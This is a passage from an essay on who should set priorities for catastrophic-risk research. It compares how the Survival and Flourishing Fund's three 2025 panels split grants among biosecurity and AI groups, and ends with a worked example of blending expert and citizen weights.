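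Part of the answer is to ask different people different questions. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which discusses dangerous scientific experiments, objects to letting a few hand-picked scientists decide how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Those scientists may be best at estimating the chance of an accident, but that doesn't qualify them to decide what chance the public should accept.

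There is little direct evidence on whether broader participation would change the order of research priorities. Cremer and Kemp cite one study in which ordinary people's intuitions about extinction partly overlapped with experts' arguments, though the results depended heavily on how the researchers framed the questions.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round is a more practical comparison because three panels could all assess the same applications. The Main panel had six members, and the Freedom and Fairness panels had three each. The figures below come from the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

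| Applicant | Main panel | Freedom panel | Fairness panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDNA (DNA synthesis screening) | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 |
| SecureBio (biosecurity) | $754,000 | $0 | $0 |
| AI Futures Project | $1,530,000 | $361,000 | $0 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 |
| All applicants | $14.97 million | $13.99 million | $1.8 million |

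The panels made very different choices. None of the Fairness panel's five largest recommendations was in either other panel's top five. The Main panel put about 15% of its money into SecureDNA and SecureBio, while the Freedom panel put in about 0.5% and the Fairness panel nothing. A funder who relied on just one panel could reach very different conclusions about how biosecurity compares with AI, depending on which one they chose.

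However, much of this difference has ordinary explanations. The Freedom and Fairness panels had instructions to look for work on concentrated power and on helping disadvantaged people, so they had little reason to pick DNA screening. Because the recommenders take turns, a zero may only mean that someone else had already provided enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's small award from the Main panel may reflect a conflict of interest, since two of that panel's members, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the institute. All the panels consisted of selected evaluators, not members of the public. The results show that a panel's membership and instructions together can change the order, but not how much membership alone matters.

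Adding panels doesn't necessarily spread power either. The Fairness panel directed only about 5% of the money, less than the fund had planned, while the Freedom panel directed more than three times the top of its planned range. The fund's matching pledges do more to involve outsiders. About $9.7 million of the recommended money depended on other donors giving to the same organisations, although people with money to donate aren't representative of the public.

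The three-agenda example suggests that experts may lose less than they fear by sharing power. Suppose the experts choose weights of 5, 3 and 2, but a citizens' panel would choose 2, 3 and 5. Averaging them gives 3.5, 3 and 3.5, which makes the best split of the new $10 million nothing for A, $4 million for B and $6 million for C. Compared with the experts' preferred split, this compromise does only about 4% less good by the experts' weights and 12% more by the citizens' weights.

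The loss is this small partly because A already has so much funding. It would be far larger if the citizens had misjudged a fact. For example, if research on agenda C could never succeed, the compromise would do 44% less good than the best split between A and B. Each weight combines two judgments, so a funder could ask a broad panel how much a problem matters and ask specialists how much of it researchers could solve.
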